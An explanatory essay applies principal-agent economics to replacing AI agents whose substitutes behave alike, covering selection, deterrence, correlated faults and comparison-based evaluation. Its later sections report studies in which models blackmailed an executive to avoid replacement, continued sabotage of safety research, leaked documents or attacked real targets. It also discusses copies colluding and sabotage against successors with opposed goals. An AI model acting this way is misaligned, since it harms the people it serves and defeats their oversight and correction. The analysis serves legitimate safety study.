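# Replacing an AI agent when every available substitute behaves the same way

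## What does the threat of dismissal do?

In economics, a principal is a person or organisation that delegates work and bears the result, and an agent is whoever does the work. A shop owner who hires a bookkeeper is a principal, and so are the shareholders of a company that managers run. The agent usually knows more about the job than the principal and wants some things the principal does not, so the principal gets less than a perfectly faithful agent would have delivered. This shortfall is called agency loss. Companies now also delegate work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The shortfall appears there too, for instance when an agent reports finishing work it has not done. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) similarly defines agency loss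 for such systems as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system did.

The standard accounting of what delegation costs comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, a paper about managers who run companies that other people own. They add up three items:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. The term covers inspection, and also budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules.
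- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure that the principal gets compensation for bad conduct.
- Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both have taken these precautions.

Suppose a shop owner pays 2,000 a year to have the books checked, the bookkeeper pays 300 for insurance against mistakes, and mistakes that nobody catches still cost 1,500. The agency costs total 3,800. Jensen and Meckling warn against calling that sum waste. Perfect obedience isn't available for free, and the owner delegates because the arrangement is worth more than it costs.

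"Theory of the Firm" argues that competition from other potential managers limits how far the present one can stray from the owner's interests, and that the divergence grows with the cost of replacing him. The divergence stays small if the job requires little knowledge specific to the firm, if the owner can easily judge performance, and if the search for a successor is cheap. An AI agent largely meets the first and last conditions. A firm can often start a different model the same day, although it may have to rework the instructions and tools it built around the old one. But cheap replacement is of limited use if the replacement behaves the same way, a problem that hardly needs mentioning with human managers because no two are alike.

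### Selection and deterrence

Dismissal can reduce agency loss through selection or deterrence. Selection replaces the agent with a better one, as when an owner fires a bookkeeper who keeps entering invoices twice and hires someone careful. Deterrence improves the work of an agent who stays. A bookkeeper who is no more careful by nature than the first may still check every column again because she needs the job and knows that the owner reads the accounts. The distinction is familiar from the study of elections, where *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) contrasts selecting good types of politician with sanctioning poor performance.

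Rauba and colleagues apply the economic concepts of adverse selection and moral hazard to AI agents. In adverse selection, the principal does not know what type of agent it has taken on. In moral hazard, it does not see what the agent does once at work. Selection is a response to the first problem and deterrence to the second.

This section examines the claim that dismissal limits agency loss only if a substitute would behave better. A substitute is any agent, human or AI, that the principal could replace the current agent with at a bearable cost. The claim holds almost by definition for selection. If every available bookkeeper mistakenly enters the same share of invoices twice, an owner who replaces one pays for the change and gets books with the same rate of error. The differences among candidates limit how much selection can recover, and this limit can be stated formally.

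The threat of dismissal may still deter an agent even if every available substitute would behave the same way. A bookkeeper who checks her columns because she fears losing her wages cares what her successor would be like only if it makes her doubt that the owner would dismiss her. In some economic models, the threat keeps some force even when the successor would be identical. Whether the threat deters therefore needs a separate argument.

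Part of that argument concerns what the agent wants. In a gold mine example from Rauba and colleagues, a worker's effort, which the employer cannot see, raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. A rich find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. On a fixed wage the worker shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a rich find makes the effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The worker is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from incentives, and it depends on the worker caring about $100.

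An AI agent may have no interests that dismissal would threaten. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, lists fines, the loss of a licence and sometimes criminal liability as penalties that human agents can face for misconduct. It points out that AI agents need not have the interests that make such penalties work. Designers could try to build those interests in, but the paper warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with its principal over money, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

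*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from a simulated society of AI agents with rules and punishments. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on regardless. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more of the conflict it wanted. Because the sanctions were so concentrated, this is close to a study of a single agent with unusual instructions, but it does show that an agent can have full information about a penalty and not respond to it. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on what happens to it.

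The threat of dismissal can also make an agent behave worse. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which leading models from several developers misbehaved after learning they would soon be replaced.

### Copies, versions and vendors

A firm can "dismiss" an AI agent in three ways. It can stop one running copy of a model, switch to an older or newer version of the model, or leave the vendor (the company that trains the model and sells access to it) and buy from another.

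Stopping a copy is the easiest way to dismiss an AI agent, but it does nothing to fix bad character. A trained model is a file of numbers that a server loads and runs. In 2024, when some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same file, which never changes. If a model cheats on one hard task in twenty, the copy that the firm starts this morning will have the same cheating rate as the copy that cheated yesterday.

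Replacing the agent can still help in two small ways. If a misleading document in a long session caused the trouble, a fresh start removes it. And because a model's output is partly random, a second attempt may come out better. Neither changes the agent's disposition, its stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as cheating when a task is hard or admitting errors.

When a human bookkeeper cheats, the owner learns something about that bookkeeper and very little about the others in town. But when one copy of a model cheats, the firm learns something about every copy, including those with clean records, so it makes sense to dismiss the whole version. Askell and Carlsmith also place the danger at the level of the version in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic is training for. They write that "a given iteration of Claude could turn out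 to have harmful values".

Versions do differ in behaviour. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether several of Anthropic's models would sabotage research on AI safety. It found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6. But neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began any sabotage spontaneously, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models had. A customer who moved to the newest version would have had fewer refusals but more continued sabotage. Customers can still use a twofold difference like this to choose between versions, provided they know about it.

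Models from different vendors can also behave differently. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports another test, in which AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts come from one challenge and depend on how many runs each model had, so they don't show how much more inclined one model is to take such actions than another. They are still some evidence against the idea that all models behave as the same agent.

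The firm has unequal power over the copy, the version and the vendor. It can stop a copy at any time, but it can choose only among the versions the vendor still offers. Leaving the vendor brings the largest switching cost, meaning the money, time and work a principal loses by changing agents.

### What the dispute over AI catastrophe assumed about substitutes

The same question underlies a dispute that began in 2019. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people might gradually lose control to AI systems. In the first, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing what it can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, at the expense of what it cannot measure so well, such as actual safety. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, since performing well is a good way to obtain it. Christiano writes that such systems come to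 dominate "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Giving more work to the systems that seem nice does not solve this, because seeming nice then becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. This scenario ends in what he calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems go wrong together and people cannot recover.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano as predicting an explosion of agency rents, the extra that agents earn because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything they know and do. Hanson thought this was at odds with what economists knew about agents. He pointed out that economic models typically assume perfectly rational, and therefore infinitely smart, agents, and still tend to find modest rents and modest failures. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing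 people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the king does worse when the candidates are more capable.

But the king has a pool of candidates to choose from. Hanson's list of what makes agency problems harder includes agents who are more unique, agents who can coordinate more easily, and information that is hidden from other agents as well as from the principal. No copy of a model is unique, so none can hold out for special terms. But copies may find it easy to coordinate, and a rival with the same blind spots as the first agent is a poor source of information about what that agent did. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on rivals being willing and able to expose one another, which a large number of candidates does not guarantee.

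Stuart Armstrong criticized the example on different grounds in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He listed child rulers whose agents had removed them, including Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed and probably killed him. Armstrong argued that economists study settings in which strong institutions punish gross betrayal, so Hanson was assuming that institutions or rivals would keep AI agents in check. A reader objected that the list proves little unless child rulers were deposed more often than adult ones. That is a fair criticism of the historical evidence, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's point about rivals.

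The fullest treatment is Carlier and Davidson (2020), *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said it did not, since AI systems might earn ordinary rents and do harm later, when they used their accumulated influence in competition or conflict with people. Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the economic models transfer easily. The models' results depend heavily on their assumptions, and after a long search they had found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

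They did see one reason why AI agents might extract less than human ones. Competition among AI agents could be fiercer, because an AI is easy to copy and run, whereas teaching a skilled worker's knowledge to another person takes years. In support, they quoted an economics paper on how a principal might auction a job among several "otherwise identical" agents and pick the one with the smallest incentive problem.

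The argument depends on the word "otherwise". The candidates in that auction are equally able but differ in how hard it is to keep them honest, and the principal gains by choosing one who is easier to keep honest. If they are identical in this respect as well, the auction can still drive down the price, but it cannot find a more honest agent. Ten thousand copies bidding against one another might work for almost nothing and all skip the same part of the job. Hanson himself notes that a principal can get less of what it wants even from an agent who earns no extra rent.

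In *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (Biais and Landier, 2020), a later revision of the quoted paper, similarity among agents is a good thing. Managers like complex tasks because complexity brings larger rents, and competition from older managers restrains them. The restraint is weak because older managers have shorter horizons and are harder to motivate, which makes them imperfect substitutes for the young, so rents gradually rise. An economist would therefore want closer substitutes, meaning agents who can do the job on equally good terms. But two AI models can be very close substitutes in this sense while sharing every fault.

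Christiano's pessimism is also warranted only if the available substitutes have the same fault or people cannot tell the sound ones from the others. One reader of his essay replied that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a collapse. That reply works only if the systems' interests differ enough to stop them from acting together.

Carlier and Davidson mention in passing that if people could not hold AI agents to their agreements, they would soon notice and stop using them. This last resort would replace the whole class of agents with human workers, restoring the difference in behavior that selection needs. It assumes that people notice in time and can afford to go back. Christiano expected that reducing society's dependence on brittle machines might be very expensive.

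## How much can switching recover when substitutes are alike?

A principal who is free to switch will keep an agent until the loss it causes exceeds the loss under the best available substitute plus the switching cost. That sum is a ceiling on agency loss. Suppose a bookkeeper's mistakes cost a shop 9,000 a year, the best replacement's mistakes would cost 6,000, and switching would cost the equivalent of 1,000 a year. The ceiling is 7,000, so the owner should switch. If the best replacement's mistakes would also cost 9,000, the ceiling rises to 10,000 and the owner is better off keeping the current bookkeeper.

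Having several candidates lowers the ceiling, provided they differ. A small model can show by how much, using illustrative numbers that nobody has fitted to real agents.

### The best of four

Suppose the agents' annual losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000. About two agents in three then lose between $6,000 and $14,000 a year. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' losses. At r = 0, the principal can't learn anything about one agent's loss from another's, and at r = 1, all agents lose the same amount.

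Each loss is then the sum of the mean, a part common to all agents, and a part specific to the individual agent. The common part accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and the individual part has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − r). This split is possible because equally correlated normal variables can be written as combinations of independent ones, a standard fact that *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) also uses to study a maximum.

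A principal who tests n candidates and hires the best can gain only from the individual parts, because the shared part comes along with whichever agent it picks. The expected loss is therefore

10 − 4 × √(1 − r) × m,

where m is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For four candidates m is 1.03, a value that follows from a table in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026). For now, assume that the tests are perfect and that switching costs 1. The last column gives the ceiling when the shared part turns out two standard deviations worse than average.

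| Correlation r | Expected loss, best of four | Ceiling | Ceiling with a bad shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 19 |

When substitutes are moderately alike, with a correlation of r = 0.5, the principal on average still keeps 71% of the gain it would get from independent candidates. It keeps 32% at 0.9 and only 10% at 0.99. Real models' mistakes overlap, so the first row is too optimistic, but how much gain the overlap removes depends heavily on whether the correlation is nearer 0.5 or 0.9.

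Adding candidates helps little. At r = 0.9, the best of a hundred candidates has an expected loss of 6.8, slightly worse than the 6.6 expected from the best of three independent agents. Matching the best of four independent agents would take over a thousand candidates, but only a handful of suppliers offer the most capable models.

Assuming a bell curve could make these results look too good. Viakhirev and colleagues list bounds showing that m for four candidates can't exceed 1.13 under any distribution of the individual parts, as long as all four draw from the same one. But m can be much lower. If 99 agents in 100 are equally good and the other is disastrous, taking the best of four improves on the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation, because almost any choice would have avoided the disastrous agent. In that case, selection mainly helps to avoid the rare bad agent.

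### When the shared part is bad

Similar agents can all be bad at once, and the averages in the table hide this, their worst feature. At r = 0.9, the shared part has a standard deviation of 3.8, and about one time in 44 it is at least two standard deviations worse than average. When it is exactly two standard deviations worse, a typical agent loses 17.6 and the best of four loses 16.3. A principal with a typical agent can still gain 1.3 by moving to the best one, but loses 1 in switching. The ceiling on the principal's loss has then risen to 17.3, so it gives the least protection when the principal most needs it.

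The chance that all four agents would lose more than 16.3 is about one in 90,000 if they are independent, compared with about one in 40 if they are correlated at r = 0.9.

Human workers can still limit the loss if their faults have different causes from the AI agents' faults. Suppose the loss with a human would be 12 and going back to one would cost 3. The ceiling is then at most 15, and a principal facing the bad draw would give up AI agents altogether. But if the firm has let its staff go and going back would cost 8, the human option would only limit the loss to 20, so the ceiling returns to 17.3.

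The same arithmetic favours the principal when the shared part is good. If it is two standard deviations better than average, a typical agent loses 2.4 and the best of four loses 1.1. Choosing the best agent still recovers only 1.3, but even a principal who picked at random would lose little. Similarity is therefore harmful only when the agents share a fault. If all developers succeeded in training honest, careful agents, the lack of variety would do their customers almost no harm.

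Over time, it matters more whether the shared part grows as agents are given more to do. It might if agents all neglect what people cannot measure, as in Christiano's first scenario, since that neglect does more harm when agents handle whole projects than when they draft single emails. If wider responsibilities double the spread of the shared part and leave the individual parts unchanged, the correlation rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. When the shared part is two standard deviations worse than average, the best of four agents then has a loss of 23.9 instead of 16.3, and choosing it still reduces the loss by only 1.3. If the individual differences doubled as well, that reduction would also double, so selection falls behind only if the shared part grows faster than the differences.

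Some evidence suggests that a second attempt might help even when the substitute is similar. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They gave several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, software repairs and safety questions, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. If this holds for longer assignments, more of the damage will come from accidents that a second attempt might avoid.

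The larger share of error from variance is evidence against a growing shared part, but only limited evidence. Total error also tends to rise on harder tasks, so bias can increase in absolute terms even as its share falls. Hägele and colleagues also measured each model against itself, which doesn't show whether different models make the same errors. Two models could each have a small consistent error that is exactly the same, and switching between them would not remove it.

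### What imperfect tests do to the gain

So far we have assumed that the principal knows every candidate's loss exactly. In practice it has only test scores, which mix true differences with noise. Animal breeders have the same problem when they choose parents by measured traits. Walsh (2016), in lecture notes on genetics, writes the expected improvement as the product of the intensity of selection, its accuracy, and the spread of the true values. Accuracy is the correlation between the measured trait and the true value.

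In the model, the intensity is 1.03 and the spread is 4 × √(1 − r). A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences among the candidates. If noise is the test's only flaw, its accuracy is the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of one half keeps 71% of the gain. With independent candidates, the gain drops from 4.1 to 2.9, and the best of four loses 7.1.

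The same test is less reliable when candidates are alike. Among independent candidates, true losses have a standard deviation of 4, so test noise with the same standard deviation gives a reliability of one half. At r = 0.9, the true differences have a standard deviation of only 1.3, and reliability falls to 9%. The gain is then 0.4, so the chosen agent loses 9.6 on average. Its measured loss would average 5.7, because the candidate with the best score usually benefited from luck. A principal that took the scores at face value would give up 1 to replace a typical agent, expecting to reduce its loss by more than 4, but would reduce it by only 0.4 on average.

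Viakhirev and colleagues studied how much this kind of luck inflates a winner's score. In one experiment, they tested eight configurations of one small language model, which differed in prompting and in how randomly the model chose its words, and picked the one that scored highest on a sample from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. When each configuration answered a separate set of 8 questions, the winner's score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.1 points. The chosen configuration's true accuracy was 2.5 points below the best available with separate questions and 0.4 points below with shared ones.

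Asking every candidate the same questions helps because a hard question lowers all their scores together without changing the ranking. It also takes more grading, since eight candidates answering the same 64 questions produce eight times as many answers. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two methods chose about equally well.

A test can also be consistent without measuring what the principal cares about. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, each with an internal reliability of at least 0.93, which is excellent for such tests. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the same traits.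 The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09.

The ratings were also noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could not have reached a correlation above about 0.55 to 0.78. Noise explains only part of the gap, because the correlation was −0.14 for guardedness (how cautious a model is), the trait the raters measured most reliably. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness. A firm choosing among four independent agents using a test with an accuracy of 0.09 would gain 0.4, compared with 4.1 using a perfect test.

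The accuracy in the formula should therefore be the correlation between benchmark scores and conduct on the job, which few people have measured. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark covering 37 behaviours related to alignment, leaves to future work whether its scores predict incident reports or user complaints. Until someone checks, a buyer cannot know how much a difference in such scores will affect conduct in its own office.

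### Judging agents by comparison

A principal also has to decide when the present agent is bad enough to replace. Comparing it with other agents seems natural, and economists have good arguments for doing so. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes an agent whose result is the sum of its effort and factors outside its control. Other agents' results are useful when they reveal something about those factors. If every bookkeeper in town is late in the month the tax office changes its forms, a business owner learns that her own bookkeeper was probably not slacking. Economists call this relative performance evaluation, an idea Holmström helped develop in 1982.

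If two agents have the same outside luck, subtracting one's result from the other's removes that luck and leaves only what differs between them. Nalebuff and Stiglitz say in *Prizes and incentives* that one advantage of pay based on relative performance is that rewards adjust automatically to common changes in the environment.

But subtraction removes a shared fault as completely as it removes shared luck. Suppose four AI agents all give the wrong answer to a question about tax. The question may have been badly worded, which is bad luck, or all four may have learned the same mistake in training. Their ranking is the same either way. In the model at r = 0.9, the best of four beats a typical agent by 1.3 whether the typical agent loses 2.4, 10 or 17.6. A principal that looks only at the gaps between agents cannot tell which case it is in. The automatic adjustment that Nalebuff and Stiglitz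 praise therefore lowers the standard for everyone as the shared fault gets worse.

Regulators use the same method on companies. Local monopolies have little reason to cut their costs, so Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposes basing the price each one receives on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. If three firms each have costs of 100 and each receives the average cost of the other two, a firm that cuts its costs to 90 still gets 100 and keeps the extra 10. In Shleifer's model, every firm then makes the socially efficient effort to reduce costs. He notes that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

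This can correct one kind of shared fault. If all three firms are wasteful, each can profit by cutting its own waste, so the waste should not last even though comparing the firms would not reveal it. The remedy works only if a firm can correct the fault and gains by doing so. Suppose instead that all three skip pipe repairs costing 10 a year, which the regulator does not inspect. Their costs fall to 90, so their prices fall to 90. Comparing the firms would not reveal the neglect, and a firm that resumed the repairs would lose 10 a year because its price would stay at 90.

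Something like this may have happened to water companies in England and Wales. Their economic regulator, Ofwat, sets how much revenue they may collect over five years, based largely on past data and industry benchmarks. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the system for the UK and Welsh governments, warned that if companies had spent too little on maintenance, this approach could carry the shortfall into the next period. Companies could also count money they had not spent on maintenance as an efficiency saving and use it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends.

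The Commission stated much of this conditionally, and some of the complaints came from poorly performing companies that stood to gain from higher allowances. The use of past data also contributed, so comparison was only part of the problem. The Commission still wanted to keep benchmarking, which it considered necessary to protect customers. It also wanted to add supervisors with engineering expertise who would get to know each company.

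In this literature, similarity between suppliers can also be useful. Auriol and Laffont (1992), in *Regulation by Duopoly*, give two separate reasons why a regulator might pay for two suppliers when one could do the job. One is the sampling effect, which Auriol (1993), in *Monopole ou duopole*, describes as the saving from using the cheaper of two producers. This saving is the best-of-four calculation with two candidates, and it shrinks as their costs become more alike. The other is the yardstick effect, which arises when the firms' costs are correlated. A firm that exaggerates its costs then risks being contradicted by the other firm's report, so it can extract less money from its private information.

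In Auriol's setting, a buyer whose suppliers are alike loses some of the benefit of choice but gains a better check on what each one reports. There, the firms' circumstances are alike, and each firm reports in its own interest. A buyer of AI agents could try the same check by asking two agents separately how long a job will take and questioning the one that gives the longer estimate. But if the agents share a tendency to exaggerate, their reports will agree and both will be wrong. Holmström also warns that comparing agents who work together can lead them to collude, and agents with the same habits may produce matching reports without colluding.

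To detect a shared fault, the principal needs a standard that does not come from the agents. For example, it could plant 100 errors in a set of accounts and have four agents look for them. If all four miss the same 30, ranking the agents shows only a tie, while counting the missed errors shows that nearly a third got through. This works only where the principal knows the right answer. If it must use one agent to check another's work, the count will leave out any errors that both miss.

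## Can dismissal deter an agent whose successor is the same?

The threat of dismissal can deter misconduct only if the agent would lose something by leaving. Suppose a bookkeeper would save effort worth 5 to her by skipping a tedious check on the accounts. If the owner finds out, she loses her job. She will do the check as long as

gain from misconduct ≤ chance of detection × discounted (value of staying − value after dismissal).

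The value is discounted because she values a later benefit less than the same benefit today. If the job is worth 2 a month more to her than her next best option, and each month counts for nine tenths as much as the month before, the coming months are worth 18 now in total. A certain loss of 18 outweighs the gain of 5 from skipping the check. An even chance of losing the job also outweighs it, because the average loss is 9. At a one in four chance, the average loss is only 4.5, so she skips the check.

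This condition does not include the successor's character. That character can still matter if it changes what the agent has left after dismissal or whether the principal will carry out the threat. An owner who finds every skipped check but dismisses the bookkeeper only half the time deters her no better than one who finds half of them and always dismisses her.

### Economic models with identical successors

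In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) describe a labour market in which all workers are identical. Workers dislike effort, and firms catch shirkers only some of the time. A firm that fires a shirker replaces him with an identical worker, so it gains nothing from the exchange itself. Workers still make the effort because a fired worker faces a spell of unemployment.

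The spell has to be long enough to hurt. Workers will not shirk if the wage is at least

z + e + (e/q) × (b/u + r),

where z is unemployment benefit, e is what the effort costs the worker, q is the rate at which firms catch shirkers, b is the rate at which workers leave jobs for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate, and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. Take e = 5 a year, q = 0.5, b = 0.1, r = 0.05 and no benefit. The lowest wage that prevents shirking is then 15.5 when unemployment is 10%, 25.5 when it is 5%, and 105.5 when it is 1%. At full employment no wage is high enough, since a fired worker finds an equally good job at once.

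An AI model dropped by one customer is in roughly the position of a worker fired at full employment, who can quickly find another job. The same version keeps serving its other customers, so losing one does not make it idle. Only the vendor can do that, by retiring the version. Even a model that wanted to keep running would therefore have little reason to fear being dropped by a single customer.

Dismissal carries no stigma when workers are identical, because the next employer knows that a fired worker is no less honest than anyone else. The fired worker still loses his wages, though. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed identical workers so that they could study incentives separately from the problem of choosing among different workers.

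Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, reaches a similar result for elections. Voters see only how well they fare, which is the officeholder's effort multiplied by luck. The officeholder sees the luck before deciding how hard to work. All candidates have the same preferences and abilities, so voters cannot hope for a better one. They can only set a standard and vote out anyone who falls short.

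In the simplest version, luck is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and each unit of effort lowers the officeholder's payoff by one unit. Suppose keeping office is worth 0.6 more than losing it, after discounting. The best standard for the voters is half of that, 0.3. With luck of 0.75, the officeholder can meet the standard with effort of 0.4, and does so because 0.4 is less than 0.6. With luck of 0.4, the standard would require effort of 0.75, so the officeholder does nothing and loses office. Voters get 0.3 half the time, and would get nothing without the threat of dismissal.

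Here it helps voters that the candidates are the same. They lose nothing by voting the officeholder out after a bad term, because the challenger will do just as well. The officeholder knows this, and so has no reason to expect re-election after a bad term.

In Ferejohn's model, the threat of dismissal is weaker when a defeated officeholder is likely to return, as in a two-party system where each party returns to office as soon as the other disappoints. A firm that switches back and forth between two AI models has the same problem. Ferejohn also assumes that candidates do not collude, which he considers plausible when there are many of them. Two parties that could make a binding deal might take turns in office and both do little. Copies of one model might do the same without a deal, since each could expect the next to reason as it does.

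### Small differences and switching costs

Fearon shows that the voters' indifference disappears once candidates differ even slightly. He defines an officeholder as accountable if she is obliged to act for the voters and they can reward or punish her for how she does it. But voters who look ahead will use that power to pick whoever will serve them best next term. When candidates differ, past performance matters to these voters only as evidence of who is the better type, so the threat to punish a bad term loses force.

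An employer faces the same temptation to break a promise. Suppose it has promised to dismiss any bookkeeper whose mistakes cost more than 12,000 in a year, and the current bookkeeper's mistakes have just cost 13,000. Based on her longer record, the employer expects her mistakes to cost 9,500 next year, while a newcomer's would cost 10,000 on average. Dismissing her would cost the employer an expected 500, so it breaks its promise and keeps her. A bookkeeper who foresees this has less reason to be careful.

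If switching is costly, the threat of dismissal isn't credible, because a principal that considers only future payoffs would never pay to bring in an identical successor. The voters in Ferejohn's model and the firms in Shapiro and Stiglitz's avoid this problem because replacement costs them nothing.

Real principals may have to commit to dismissal in advance, for instance with a contract that ends automatically after a certain number of serious errors. An employer with a hundred bookkeepers might also dismiss one at a loss to keep the others careful. For that to work on AI agents, the dismissal would have to be mentioned in their training or instructions, because a fresh copy has no other information.

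Differences among agents don't always undermine the threat of dismissal. If agents differ in honesty, one that cheats is probably a dishonest type, so a principal that looks ahead wants to replace it anyway, and the same decision serves both selection and deterrence. A dishonest agent that wants to stay may even imitate an honest one, although Christiano's worry about influence-seeking systems applies, since the agent may keep up the imitation only as long as it benefits from it.

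Differences in qualities other than honesty weaken the threat of dismissal. A firm may keep a model that sometimes cheats if it writes better code than its rivals, and then the firm's threat to dismiss cheaters is not credible. If every model cheats equally often and they differ only in skill, a forward-looking firm will choose on skill alone.

### What an AI agent might lose

The bookkeeper loses her wages. What an AI agent loses depends on what it values, if it values anything.

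An agent that values its own tenure gets no comfort from an identical successor, just as a worker in Shapiro and Stiglitz's market gets none from knowing that an equally good worker has replaced him. The threat of dismissal can deter such an agent, but the principal has to know what the agent counts as itself. If it cares about the running copy, ending a session is a penalty. If it cares about the version, ending one session is no penalty while other copies run. If it cares about a whole family of models, it may not mind when a newer version replaces it.

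An agent that values only outcomes is different. An agent that works for a charity and cares only about the survival of forests could exaggerate a fire risk in a report to win money for its favourite project. Winning the money would be worth 5 to it, and its future work in the post is worth 18, both measured by the benefit to forests. If a successor would pursue a share s of the same ends, the agent loses only 18 × (1 − s) by being replaced. The table gives the point at which dismissal stops deterring it.

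| Share of misconduct the charity catches | Expected penalty if s = 0 | Deterrence fails once s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 0.72 |
| Three quarters | 13.5 | 0.63 |
| Half | 9 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 4.5 | It fails even at s = 0 |

If the successor has exactly the same goals, dismissal doesn't penalize the agent, however good the inspection is. The charity could dismiss ten such agents in a row, and each would exaggerate the risk before it left.

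This similarity also has an advantage for the principal. The agent would give up as much as 18 × (1 − s) to prevent its replacement, so it has no reason to resist an identical successor (s = 1). If the successor had opposed goals, for example because it worked for a logging company, s would be negative. At s = −1 the agent stands to lose 36, which is both the strongest deterrent in the example and the strongest motive for sabotage. When replacement depends on the agent's behaviour, the agent can keep its post by behaving well. Once the principal has decided to replace it regardless, the agent may be able to keep its post by resisting, but not by behaving well.

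An agent that doesn't care about keeping its position or about outcomes neither loses anything by being dismissed nor gains anything from misconduct. If it cheats, it does so out of a habit left by training, so the deterrence condition does not apply to it. A warning in its instructions might still change its behavior, because it learned from human writing in which people fear for their jobs. But that writing includes resentful employees as well as diligent ones, so it is hard to predict whether the agent would behave better or worse.

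### How models reacted to their replacement

In 2025 Anthropic published the simulations by Lynch and colleagues that Rauba and colleagues cite. Sixteen models from several developers each played an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it used the affair to blackmail him.

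In one condition, the agent had instructions to serve American interests and its successor had the opposite goal. In another, the agent had no assigned goal and the emails described a successor with exactly the same priorities and better performance.

| Model | Blackmail rate, successor with opposed goals | Blackmail rate, successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
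| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Fifteen of the sixteen models blackmailed the executive at least occasionally in the first condition, and all fifteen did so less often in the second. The average blackmail rate across all sixteen fell from 62% to 33%. GPT-4.1 behaved like an agent that values only outcomes, since it had no reason to resist a successor with the same goals. Claude Opus 4 looks more like an agent that values keeping its own position.

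The comparison can't establish this, however, because the second condition changed the successor's goals and removed the agent's own. Another test suggests the assigned goal matters by itself. Anthropic gave sixteen models a goal that conflicted with the company's direction and guaranteed that nobody would shut them down. All of them still leaked confidential documents in some runs, at rates from 4% to 100%. Part of the fall in blackmail may therefore come from the missing goal. An experiment to isolate the effect of similarity would have to keep the agent's assigned goal and give the successor the same one.

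The models' written reasoning suggests several motives. Some models doubted that the successor shared their priorities, so they acted as if it were less similar to them than the emails described. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

The setting was also contrived, because the researchers closed off the harmless options and adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They knew of no case of such misbehavior in real use. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it described the situation as real and 6.5% of the runs where it described it as a test.

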